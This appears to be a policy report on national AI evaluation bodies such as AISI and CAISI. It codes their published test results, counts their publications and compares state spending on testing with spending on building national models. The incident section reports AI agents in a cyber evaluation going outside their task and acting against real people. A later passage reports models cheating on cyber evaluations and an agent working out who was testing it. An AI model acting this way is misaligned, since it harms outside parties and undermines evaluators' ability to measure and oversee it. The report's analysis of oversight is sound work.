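A British law would probably have prevented this only in part. The White House made a request, which a company with a legal duty in Britain would have had good reason to refuse. But a developer could have kept the model off the British market, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1 by limiting it to American organisations. And if the US government had used export controls, as it did in June, a British law would have left the company with conflicting duties, and most of its staff and computers are in the US. The EU's powers have the same weakness because they apply mainly to models that developers offer in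 Europe.

Legal power is therefore more dependable against a reluctant company than against that company's own government, and more useful after release than before. For a country without a leading developer, the best available arrangement is probably a legal right to test any model on its market, supplemented by voluntary agreements for earlier and deeper access. If those agreements failed, the country could still demand a version by law and test it on release day, whereas AISI in September could test only what was available to the public.

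## Published evaluation results

In December 2025, AISI published an overview of two years of testing, which covered more than 30 models but was not meant to compare them. The same month, the US centre published a short report on one Chinese model. Each counts as one publication despite the difference in scope, so an analyst has to record what publications contain before counting them.

### A coding sheet

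| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Named, reported only as part of a group, or not named |
| Timing | Days from the model's release to publication, and the date of testing if known |
| Risk areas | Each area tested, such as cyber, biology or safeguards |
| Method and test budget | Whether the body gives its settings, the number of attempts and the token limit |
| Uncertainty | Whether the main results have error bars or ranges |
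| Repeatability | Whether an outsider could get the same model and tasks and run the test again |
| National model | Whether the model comes from the country's own national programme |

The fields should stay separate because a low entry isn't always a fault. If a testing body published its hardest biology tasks, outsiders could repeat the test, but the tasks might help an attacker, and developers could train their next models on them. The date of testing matters because a body may test a model weeks before release and publish the results only after release.

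### Four reports and a joint exercise

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for models as a group. By 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. They also completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. AISI found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some types of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier.

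AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, but this headline figure soon went out of date. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes a later AISI post that gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, an estimate AISI had reached internally in February 2026 but published only in May. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and almost six at the second. For about three months, AISI's public figure therefore implied much slower growth than its latest internal estimate.

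The US centre, then still called CAISI, has published more detail on single models. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cyber security as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in 10 exploit-writing tasks that had no obviously harmful purpose.

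The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. One success in 10 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is more useful for comparison.

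The fourth report covers an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested earlier. CAISI also measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which is not a test for dangerous capabilities. The answers agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

| Field | Trends Report | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
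|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | AISI | CAISI | AISI and CAISI | CAISI |
| Model | Group | Named | Named | Named |
| Published after release | About seven weeks or more | 31 days | 7 days | 36 days |
| Risk areas | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, effects on society | Cyber, hijacking of agents, cyber and biology safeguards | Cyber, cyber safeguards | Cyber |
| Method and test budget | Usually 10 attempts per task, token limit not confirmed | Detailed settings, token limit not confirmed | 10 attempts at 100 million tokens for the network attack | Method in an earlier CAISI report |
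| Uncertainty | Error bars where applicable | Standard errors | 95% ranges for ExploitBench | None in the main table |
| Repeatability | Mostly not | Mostly, for GLM-5.2's capability scores | Partly | Mostly |
| National model | None identified | No | No | No |

Open-weight models can have two release dates. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, so AISI and CAISI published their results a week after the launch but four days before the weights were due. The sheet should record both intervals, because the second shows whether the warning came before anyone could download the model.

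Repeating a test doesn't always give the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report and 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment, which NIST (2026) had published six days earlier. CAISI gave an error of 0.9 points. Chance or a change in the setup might explain the gap. Results are better evidence when two bodies reach the same conclusion with different tests. AISI used its own short cyber tasks and, like CAISI, placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. On AISI's longer attack simulations, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5.

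The sheet suits joint exercises less well. In July 2025 AISI announced an exercise in which members of the international network tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and AISI led the part on cyber security. The testers also looked at how well models could judge an agent's behaviour. The organisers cared more about how to test agents than about the scores, so the exercise would look weak on a sheet designed for results. But it gave institutes practice in testing agents in several languages, which the four reports above barely cover. Joint exercises need a separate column listing what each member contributed, because a country can take part while contributing very little.

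### Twelve months of publications

In this section, a publication counts if an evaluation body posted it on its own website between 6 December 2025 and 5 December 2026 and it contains new results from tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Guidance, software, grants and partnerships don't count. A report and the post announcing it count as one publication, and a joint report counts once for each body involved.

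The UK count comes from the list of posts on AISI's blog, which has 46 entries from 11 December 2025 to 26 October 2026. Fifteen of them clearly meet the rule. Another six, such as a framework for measuring how much AI could help with fraud, are borderline. Four of the fifteen each cover one named model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

The US centre has published five reports on single models, covering the three above, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre put the DeepSeek model about eight months behind the leading American ones. NIST's list of the centre's news omits Kimi K2 Thinking, so an analyst using only that list would count four reports.

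| Member | Reports on one named model | Other publications with new results | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4, one of them joint | 11, plus up to 6 borderline | Medium |
| United States | 5, one of them joint | Not confirmed | Medium |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada, UAE | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |
| China | No single body to count | Not confirmed | None |

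Finding the missing counts requires searching each institute's site in the local language. An English-only search would probably undercount Japan and South Korea, and perhaps China most.

None of the eight separate reports on named models is about a state-funded national model. All five American reports are about Chinese models, while three of the four British ones are about American models. CAISI also scored American models for comparison.

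### Results that stay private

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. AISI had tested at least 30 models. Its blog has separate reports on two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and one post on alignment tests of three later Claude models. The US centre had published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

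Some results are too sensitive to publish, and a developer that shares an unreleased model may want a say over what evaluators publish about it. Both problems are less serious with open-weight models, because anyone can download them without an agreement with the developer. A body with little access to closed models could therefore publish more results than a body with excellent access. This may partly explain why the US centre's reports are all about Chinese models, most of which have open weights.

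Politics may be another reason. In June 2026 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. Senator Budd's office (2026) then published his letter raising the matter with two White House officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

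The publication dates don't fit a complete pause. The centre published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and one on GLM-5.3 after that model's release on 14 August. On 24 November NIST released the centre's draft guidance on uplift. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it. The centre's last separate report on an American model seems to be the joint report on o1 from December 2024, so the pause can't be the only reason for the gap in such reports.

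A body that publishes only about its country's rivals could be choosing results that suit its government. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. This is a reason for caution about how the centre selects results to publish, but it doesn't show that the published numbers are wrong. AISI's own tests of GLM-5.2 gave similar results, and AISI put its name to the Kimi K3 results.

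### Short reports and public benchmarks

AISI's study of how AI persuades people had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, two days outside the twelve-month window. Had it fallen inside, it would have added one to the count, the same as CAISI's short report on Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, AISI's work on token limits produced two blog posts and a paper, and the count of fifteen includes both posts.

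Counting pairs of a model and a risk area would partly solve this problem. The Kimi K3 report would have two pairs (cyber capabilities and cyber safeguards), and the GLM-5.2 report would have four. The Trends Report could have as many as 180 if AISI had tested 30 models in all six areas, but AISI published the results in groups, so outsiders cannot work out the true number. A body could also raise its count by testing many models shallowly. Listing each body's largest study next to its count, with the number of models, attempts or human participants, would help show how thorough its testing was.

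Public benchmarks can also make a body look more productive than it is. All eight capability benchmarks in the Kimi K2 Thinking report are public, so a university team with enough computing power could have run them. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, eight of the nine capability benchmarks are public and only two of the nine are about cyber security. The five models CAISI compared all scored 95% or more on each of the three mathematics tests, so those tests do little to distinguish the models.

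CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows why a government should write its own tests. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was also well behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap with Opus 4.8 may be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2 had seen some of the public tasks in training, or because PortBench is harder and separates strong models better.

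Rerunning public benchmarks has some value. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, which makes its other results more believable. The coding sheet could record how many tests the testing body wrote itself and how many measure a dangerous capability or a safeguard.

### Confidential totals and fixed safeguards

An overall count can credit a testing body for its confidential reports. AISI and CAISI both give such counts, but AISI counts models (30) and CAISI counts evaluations (40). A body that ran four tests on each of 10 models could report either 10 models or 40 evaluations. A usable total would give the number of models tested, the risk areas covered and the number of models tested before release.

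Outsiders can't check such a total, but a national audit office could. Its staff could also apply the coding sheet to a random sample of confidential reports and publish only the codes. That would show whether the confidential reports are better or worse than the published ones without disclosing dangerous details.

Another possible measure is whether findings led a developer to change a safeguard. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Neither source gives the number of fixes. Beaumont also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from a study of AI agents conducted with the security company Gray Swan. The biosecurity findings would barely change a combined total,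 although that work may have mattered more.

A better measure would record, for each risk area, how many vulnerabilities a body reported, how many the developer says it fixed, and how many no longer worked when the body tested again. The last number is the closest measure of prevented harm on the coding sheet. The 40-fold difference between two models' safeguards suggests that protections can improve quickly, but it doesn't show how much AISI contributed.

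This measure is biased too, because it depends on developers' willingness to confirm fixes. Work on open-weight models would also count for almost nothing, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. CAISI's reports on Chinese models would score close to zero, even though they warn people about what those models can do.

### Openness about the body's own failures

Evaluation bodies can also cause harm, and how openly they report their own failures is another useful indicator. The main example so far is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the cyber evaluation in which agents acted against real people. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, and agents went outside their task in 10 runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

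| Question | AISI's record on the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| How soon did the public learn of it? | Within nine days of detection |
| Did the body say how large it was? | Yes, 19 actions in 10 runs |
| Did it name its own mistakes? | Yes, including open internet access, no live monitoring and faulty task instructions |
| Did it tell those affected? | Yes, it contacted the affected parties it had identified |
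| Did it report on changes afterwards? | Yes, on 1 October, with an analysis of the agents' behaviour on 23 October |
| Did outsiders review it? | AISI planned a review by METR, but publication is not confirmed |

*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) covered AISI's disclosure of the incident on 6 August. AISI noticed the agents' activity on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July, so the agents may have been active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

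AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It also began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Publishing those findings would be a stronger sign of openness than the original disclosure, because nobody outside AISI could have known about those cases.

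Out-Law, a law firm's news service, mentions a 35-page technical report on the incident and reports that commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. AISI's long account of its own mistakes makes that less likely, at least on AISI's part. But AISI also described the incident as behaviour it had uncovered in a controlled evaluation. That description is generous, since its security team found the problem afterwards through general monitoring and the agents had reached people outside the test.

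Openness about weak tests also matters. On 21 July, AISI published a post saying it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could mean that some of its earlier scores are unreliable. In April, it had described how an agent in one of its test environments worked out AISI's name despite measures to prevent this. AISI probably would not have published either finding if it cared only about its reputation.

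There is no confirmed case of another member's evaluation body disclosing an incident of its own. The US centre has published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, but the guidance does not cover the centre's own record. A body with no disclosures may have had no incidents, missed them or not disclosed them, so its entry should read "none disclosed" and never rank above the entry of a body that openly reported a failure. In years without a known incident, an analyst can still check whether the body has published rules on when it must tell the public about an incident and who investigates.

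## State spending on national models, and the ratio

On 16 June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI capabilities. Later in the exchange, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute said the institute could train a British model for millions of pounds, and asked what more evidence the government needed before funding one. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister offered to raise the idea with the science department. The UK therefore has a lot of money for "sovereign AI" but no named national model. Its capacity ratio could be high, low or impossible to calculate, depending on how much of that money counts as building models.

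### Three widths of model-building money

Governments use "sovereign AI" for anything from a language model to a chip company. When another peer asked for a definition, the minister spoke of leverage over key parts of the supply chain. A comparison needs firmer boundaries than that, and three are useful:

- **Narrow:** grants, data and computing time for training or adapting a named national model.
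- **Middle:** the narrow sum plus the cost of public AI supercomputers, in proportion to their use for training models.
- **Wide:** the narrow sum plus public AI supercomputers in full, state equity funds for AI companies, and public money for AI chips and data centres.

The narrow definition of state spending needs the fewest assumptions and best fits the main reason for the ratio, which is that a government paying for a model should know what the model can do. But under this definition, a government could give ten companies free computing time, call none of their models national, and record no spending.

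The middle width corrects for this by including computing time, which is often the most valuable thing a government gives a model builder. Leaving it out makes a country that owns its computers appear to spend less than one that pays cloud companies. To count it, an analyst needs to know who used the computers and for what, but governments rarely publish that information.

The wide definition of state spending has the most figures available, because ministers like to announce large totals. It also covers governments that build models by buying shares in companies. But it can count spending that doesn't help build models, since a public data centre may mostly serve hospitals and a chip company may never sell anything to a model builder. Much of the money has also only been announced.

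Whether spending counts in the narrow sum should depend on what it buys, not on its legal form. South Korea plans to buy shares in a company that will train one frontier model. The money is for that model's chips and data, so it belongs in the narrow sum even though it is an equity investment.

### Britain's overlapping announcements

The minister's £1.6 billion combined £500 million for the Sovereign AI fund with £1.1 billion for the AI hardware plan. The fund belongs to the Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up in November 2025 with "up to" £500 million. DSIT (2026) gave the unit about a tenth of that, £49.8 million, for 2026/27 in "financial transactions", meaning shares and loans that may eventually return money to the government. The UK government announced that the unit also offers start-ups £282 million of research support, but didn't specify how much of it falls in this year.

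Some of the unit's work has little to do with general-purpose models. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) lists an £8 million investment in a dataset for drug discovery among the unit's first projects. The unit has also bought shares in Ineffable Intelligence, which the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* describes as an AI developer led by David Silver. That investment is closer to model-building, but the government hasn't called the result a national model.

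Some of the spending in the UK's hardware plan is easy to count twice. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists £750 million for a new AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. That £400 million includes £150 million committed to buying novel chips from start-ups and British firms. Up to another £150 million goes to an investment fund for hardware companies. Mitchell (2026), in *UK unveils GBP £1.1 billion AI hardware investment*, adds £120 million for a programme to help British companies design and develop chips. An analyst who read only the day's headlines might add the £400 million to the £1.1 billion investment, because the prime minister announced it separately that morning.

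The British government also plans two supercomputers with a price of £750 million. In 2025 it promised the first, in Edinburgh, which is due in 2027 and will serve science in general. The second is the AI machine in the hardware plan. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reports that it is due in 2030. The government has been inviting organisations to express interest in hosting it, so most of the money is still only promised.

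The £750 million for the AI machine may also overlap with an earlier pledge. In 2025 the government committed over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR), its network of public AI computers, by 2030. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* describes the machine as a continuation of that expansion. The wide total is £1.85 billion if the machine's cost comes out of the £1 billion, and £2.6 billion if it is all new money.

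Actual spending is harder to find. The accounts for 2025–26 show that DSIT spent £21.3 million less than planned on AI because of its supercomputer project, but the summary tables give no separate total for AIRR or the Sovereign AI Unit.

### South Korea's two projects

South Korea publishes unusually detailed figures on its national programme. It launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025 with five teams, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government is eliminating teams in stages, and LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain. Officials expect to choose two finalists early in 2027.

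The government gives these teams computing time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models. An official valued this support at about 40 billion won per team for the second half of 2026, or 120 billion won in total, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The figure is what renting the chips for those six months would cost. Rental cost is a good way to value free computing time, as long as the analyst doesn't also count the purchase of the same chips.

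A second, much larger project starts in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Participating companies must match this investment. The existing project will continue, and its two finalists can join the new one or adapt their models for particular industries.

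서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, breaks down the science ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027:

| Budget line | Won |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models and technology | 5.59 trillion |
| of which 10,000 new Nvidia GPUs | 3.85 trillion |
| of which training data | 0.80 trillion |
| Data centres, chips and AI for robots and machines | 0.80 trillion |
| AI services, including a free chatbot for the public | 1.86 trillion |
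| Education, research centres and international work | 1.17 trillion |
| **Total** | **9.42 trillion** |

*AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) still gives the total as 9.4 trillion won on 3 December, so the National Assembly's session the day before seems to have left it unchanged. The individual budget lines need checking against the final budget. None of this money has been spent yet.

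### The comparison set

The next table lists sums for models separately from wider sums. The figures for the US, the EU, Japan, India and Canada, and the model sum for Singapore, come from announcements and press reports between 2023 and 2025. They are graded low because they have not been checked against current budgets.

| Member | Narrow sum | Wider sums | Status | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
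| United Kingdom | No named model | AIRR, over £1bn to 2030; Sovereign AI, up to £500m; hardware plan, £1.1bn | Mostly announced; £49.8m of Sovereign AI allocated for 2026/27 | Medium |
| United States | $75m over five years for open models from the non-profit Ai2 | Not confirmed | Award | Low |
| European Union | €37.4m over three years for OpenEuroLLM, about €20.6m of it from the EU's digital programme | About €10bn for supercomputers and AI factories, 2021 to 2027 | Partly spent | Low |
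| Japan | ¥8.4bn for the first round of GENIAC, 2024 | About ¥1tn over five years from fiscal 2026 | First round finished; the rest announced | Low |
| South Korea | About ₩120bn for half of 2026; ₩4.7tn for the frontier project | ₩9.4tn for all the science ministry's AI work in 2027 | 2026 in progress; 2027 allocated | Medium |
| Singapore | S$70m for the programme behind SEA-LION, from 2023 | S$1bn over five years for AI; S$270m for supercomputing | Allocated | Low |
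| India | ₹19.7bn over five years for the IndiaAI Mission's model centre | ₹103.7bn for the whole mission | Allocated; spending not confirmed | Low |
| Canada | Not confirmed | C$2bn over five years for AI computing | Announced | Low |
| United Arab Emirates | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None | None |
| China | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None | None |

GENIAC is a Japanese government programme that helps companies and universities pay for the computing they need to train models. AI factories are EU-supported centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, data and advice. Singapore's wider figures come from Prabhakar and colleagues. Singapore's S$1 billion pays for much more than model training, so it is not comparable with another country's spending on a single model programme.

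These figures go out of date quickly, as Japan's case shows. If the ¥1 trillion arrives as reported, the yearly average will be ¥200 billion, more than twenty times the first round of GENIAC. A table that still used the 2024 figure would overstate Japan's ratio more than twentyfold.

### Working the ratio for the UK

The capacity ratio is

*R = E ÷ B*

where *E* is evaluation spending and *B* is model spending at a stated width, both for the same year. For the UK, *E* is AISI's £60 million for 2026/27. DSIT's budget documents of May 2026 confirm that figure, which is £9 million less than AISI's final budget for the year before.

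At the narrow width, *B* has no entry and the ratio is undefined. If the government accepted the Turing Institute's offer and paid, say, £10 million a year, the ratio would be 6. That would be by far the highest in the comparison set, even though the government would have added only a small model and no extra testing.

Calculating the middle width requires the yearly cost of AIRR and the share spent on training. £1 billion spread over the four financial years from 2026/27 is £250 million a year. Spending will probably start below that, because the government expects it to grow to over £300 million in 2029.

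The training share isn't published, but the GPU hours offered to companies allow a rough estimate. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit can each get up to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, the largest AIRR machine. The unit has announced six such companies. Computer Weekly puts the main part of the machine at 5,280 GPUs, which could supply about 46 million GPU hours a year. If all six companies got the maximum, their hours would be 13% of that. The training share could be higher, because university researchers also train models, or lower, because some of the six companies will use their hours for other work. The table therefore uses both 13% and 50%.

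For the wide width, the current budget and the announced totals give different estimates of annual spending. DSIT's digital economy budget rises by £150.3 million this year, mainly because of AIRR and Sovereign AI. This increase is a rough minimum for what the two programmes receive, because it leaves out their existing funding. Averaging the announced totals of £1.85 billion to £2.6 billion over four years gives a much higher figure, about £460 million to £650 million a year.

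| Width | Yearly model spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No named model | Undefined |
| Middle, 13% of AIRR used for training | £33m | 1.8 |
| Middle, 50% used for training | £125m | 0.48 |
| Wide, this year's budget increase | About £150m or more | 0.40 or less |
| Wide, announced sums averaged over four years | £463m to £650m | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Wide, the minister's £1.6bn treated as one year's money | £1,600m | 0.04 |

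The last row is an error, though an easy one to make. Even without it, the ratio varies by a factor of about 20. Using official documents, an advocate for AISI could say that Britain spends nine pence on testing for every pound it spends on building models, and a minister could say that it spends almost twice as much on testing as on building.

The numerator can also change. If AISI's extra £120 million is spent over the same four years, every ratio based on a four-year average rises by half.

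### South Korea and India

South Korea's institute has no confirmed budget, so these ratios assume, for illustration, that it has as much money as AISI, about 108 billion won at current exchange rates. Its real budget is probably smaller, so the ratios are probably too high.

The narrow sum for 2027 is 4.65 trillion won for the frontier project's chips and data, plus about 160 billion won for the two finalists, if each gets a year of GPU time at the 2026 price. The middle sum has to use the whole budget line for leading models and technology in place of a figure for public supercomputers, although that line includes some work on small models for phones and on cyber security. The wide sum adds the line for data centres, chips and robots, but leaves out the chatbot for the public and education.

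| Width | 2027 sum | Ratio | Ratio with the GPUs' cost spread over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ₩4.81tn | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| Middle | ₩5.59tn | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Wide | ₩6.39tn | 0.017 | 0.033 |

The choice of width matters much less here than in the UK, because one purchase of 10,000 GPUs makes up most of the budget at every width. How the cost is spread over time matters more. The GPUs will be useful for several years, so charging their full price to 2027 makes the ratio too low that year and too high afterwards. Spreading the cost over five years almost triples the narrow ratio.

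The choice of year matters most. If the first half of 2026 cost about as much as the second, the narrow sum for 2026 was 240 billion won, and the same testing budget gives a ratio of 0.45. A comparison dated December 2026 would use that ratio, but one dated a month later could give a ratio about 20 times lower, even though the institute had lost no staff or computers. An analyst should therefore publish at least three years of figures and mark the years in which a government makes a large purchase.

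The calculation is cleaner for India because one announcement covers both the numerator and the denominator. The IndiaAI Mission set aside ₹205 million over five years for "safe and trusted AI" and ₹19.7 billion for the centre that develops national models, a narrow ratio of 0.010. Adding all of the mission's ₹45.6 billion for computing to the denominator lowers the ratio to 0.003, and adding ₹19.4 billion for start-ups lowers it to about 0.002. The averaging period doesn't affect the ratio, since both figures cover the same five years. The pace of spending still could, if the mission buys chips quickly and builds up its safety work slowly.

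The Indian figures are also less open to dispute than the British ones. However broadly or narrowly the spending is counted, India has allocated more than 90 times as much to building as to safety, and the safety budget also funds work other than testing. Better data could change the exact ratio, but probably not the conclusion that testing gets very little of this money.

### Computers shared by builders and testers

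AIRR provides computing time to both sides of the ratio. The *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees dedicated time to AISI and to the Sovereign AI Unit, and lets each decide how to use its share. It doesn't say how large the shares are.

To avoid counting the same computer twice, an analyst can divide its yearly cost *C* by use. If testers use a share *a* and model builders use a share *t* for training, the ratio becomes

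*R = (E + aC) ÷ (B + tC)*

Here *B* leaves out the shared computer, and *a* and *t* together can't exceed 1. Time used by climate scientists or hospitals doesn't count toward either side of the ratio. The computer's yearly cost is its purchase price divided by its useful life in years, plus yearly spending on electricity, staff and repairs.

If AISI uses 5% of an AIRR that costs £250 million a year, its share is worth £12.5 million, which raises the numerator to £72.5 million. The middle ratio then rises from 1.8 to 2.2 if 13% of the computer's time goes to training, and from 0.48 to 0.58 if 50% does. The wide ratio counts the whole computer, so the £12.5 million must also be subtracted from its denominator.

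If a testing body pays for its computing time, the cost is already in its budget, so adding *aC* would count it twice. When testers retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive, the hours count as testing, even though the computer is doing the same kind of work as in training. Tests run by a model's own builders count as building, because the ratio is meant to measure what the government can check for itself.

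Budget totals can cause the same problem. The £2 billion for Britain's AI action plan includes AISI's £240 million and, according to Civil Service World, up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. Dividing £240 million by £2 billion gives 0.12, but this counts AISI's money on both sides of the ratio. Subtracting it from the denominator gives 0.14. This is close to the wide ratio calculated from the announced sums, which is some reassurance, although the £2 billion also pays for things unrelated to models.

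### How the ratio misleads

A cut in model spending could raise the ratio without improving any testing. In September 2026, South Korea's government was reviewing whether to go ahead with the final evaluation of its first project. If it cancelled the frontier project and kept only the two finalists, the narrow ratio in the example would rise from 0.023 to about 0.68.

The ratio also ignores private money. The $75 million American award comes to $15 million a year, and CAISSI's budget was $11 million in 2026, so the narrow ratio is high, at 0.73. But American companies build most of the world's leading models with their own money, and CAISSI's budget is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic alone spent on its operations last year. A country can get a high ratio simply because its companies don't need the state's help. In South Korea, private companies will put in at least as much as the state,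 so the ratio will include at most half of the frontier project's cost.

Replacing state spending with total spending would fix this, but companies seldom publish what they spend on training, and the ratio would no longer show how a government divides its own money. It is better to report private spending separately, where a figure exists.

The ratio also measures capacity well only if testing costs grow with building costs. Much of a testing team's cost is fixed, because the team needs biologists, cyber specialists, engineers and secure computers before it can test its first model. Testing a second model costs much less. For example, a body with £4 million a year in fixed costs that spends another £50,000 on each model would spend £4.05 million to test one model and £4.5 million to test ten. Two such bodies that each test one model are equally capable, but the ratio is about 0.10 if the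 model programme cost £40 million and about 0.001 if it cost £4 billion.

The assumption has some merit, though. A government that spends a hundred times as much probably wants a more capable model, and more capable models need harder tests, longer runs and more expert time. South Korea is explicitly aiming for the frontier with its larger project. Testing should therefore grow as governments aim for more capable models, but there is no good reason to expect it to grow in proportion to spending on chips.

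Finally, the state may recover the money it invests in equity. If the Sovereign AI Unit sells its shares at a profit, the investment will have cost the taxpayer nothing, whereas the money AISI spends on salaries can't be recovered. An analyst could count only the expected loss on investments, but few people could estimate that for a young AI company. Counting the full sum and labelling it as equity is more honest, though less precise in theory.

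### A minimum capacity

An alternative to the ratio is to ask whether a testing body has enough staff and money to do its work. A reasonable minimum might be 20 technical staff, split between cyber security, biology and chemistry, plus money for a full year of tests. At the staff costs used earlier for AISI's budget, this would come to between £3 million and £5 million a year. Paying for usage of 20 models would add about £0.2 million.

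AISI is far above this minimum. CAISI and the Canadian institute probably meet it, with $11 million and C$10 million, though Canada's money also pays for research. India's ₹41 million a year is worth about half a million dollars at market rates and perhaps $2 million in purchasing power, so India falls short unless its universities contribute a lot from their own budgets.

This measure works for the UK, which has no national model, and it doesn't change when a government cuts its model programme. It also suits testing teams because they have large fixed costs. However, somebody has to choose the number, and 20 people who could test the models of 2024 might be too few for those of 2027. A minimum should therefore list the tests a body must be able to run, with the staff and money worked out from that list and updated every year.

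### Spending and staff per model

Testing spending per national model released would at least reflect how many models need testing. But releasing one model in three sizes would cut the figure by two-thirds, even if one round of tests covers most of the risk. The measure is also undefined in a year without a release.

Fixed costs again complicate wider use of this measure. AISI tested at least 30 models in its first two years. At 15 models a year, its current budget comes to £4 million per model, while the paid usage needed to test one model thoroughly costs around $15,000. Most of the £4 million goes on research, staff and new tests that AISI can use on the next model too.

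Evaluation staff per national model is an even odder measure, because it rises when the number of competing teams falls. South Korea started with five teams, had four in the second round, has three now and will soon have two. Over that period, a body with 30 testers would go from six per model to 15 without hiring anyone. The measure isn't much use for comparing countries, but it could help with planning, for example to check whether a body can test all the competing models in the month before the government picks a winner.

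### A fixed share for testing

A government could also set aside a fixed share of every model programme for independent testing. The money would then arrive together with the thing that needs testing, and officials wouldn't have to argue for it each year. At 1%, the results would vary enormously:

| Programme | 1% of a year's money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier project, 2027 | ₩47bn ($35m) | About three times CAISSI's budget |
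| IndiaAI Mission, average year | ₹207m | As much as the mission's safety line for all five years |
| UK Sovereign AI equity, 2026/27 | £0.5m | Two or three technical staff |
| Singapore's model programme, if spread over two years | S$0.35m | About one tester |

A 1% rule would increase India's spending on testing fivefold. It would pay for almost nothing in Singapore, even though testing a small model may still require specialists in several fields. A better rule would require the larger of a minimum sum and a percentage. Small countries could pool their minimum sums and share a testing team, provided each could still decide which of its own models the team examined.

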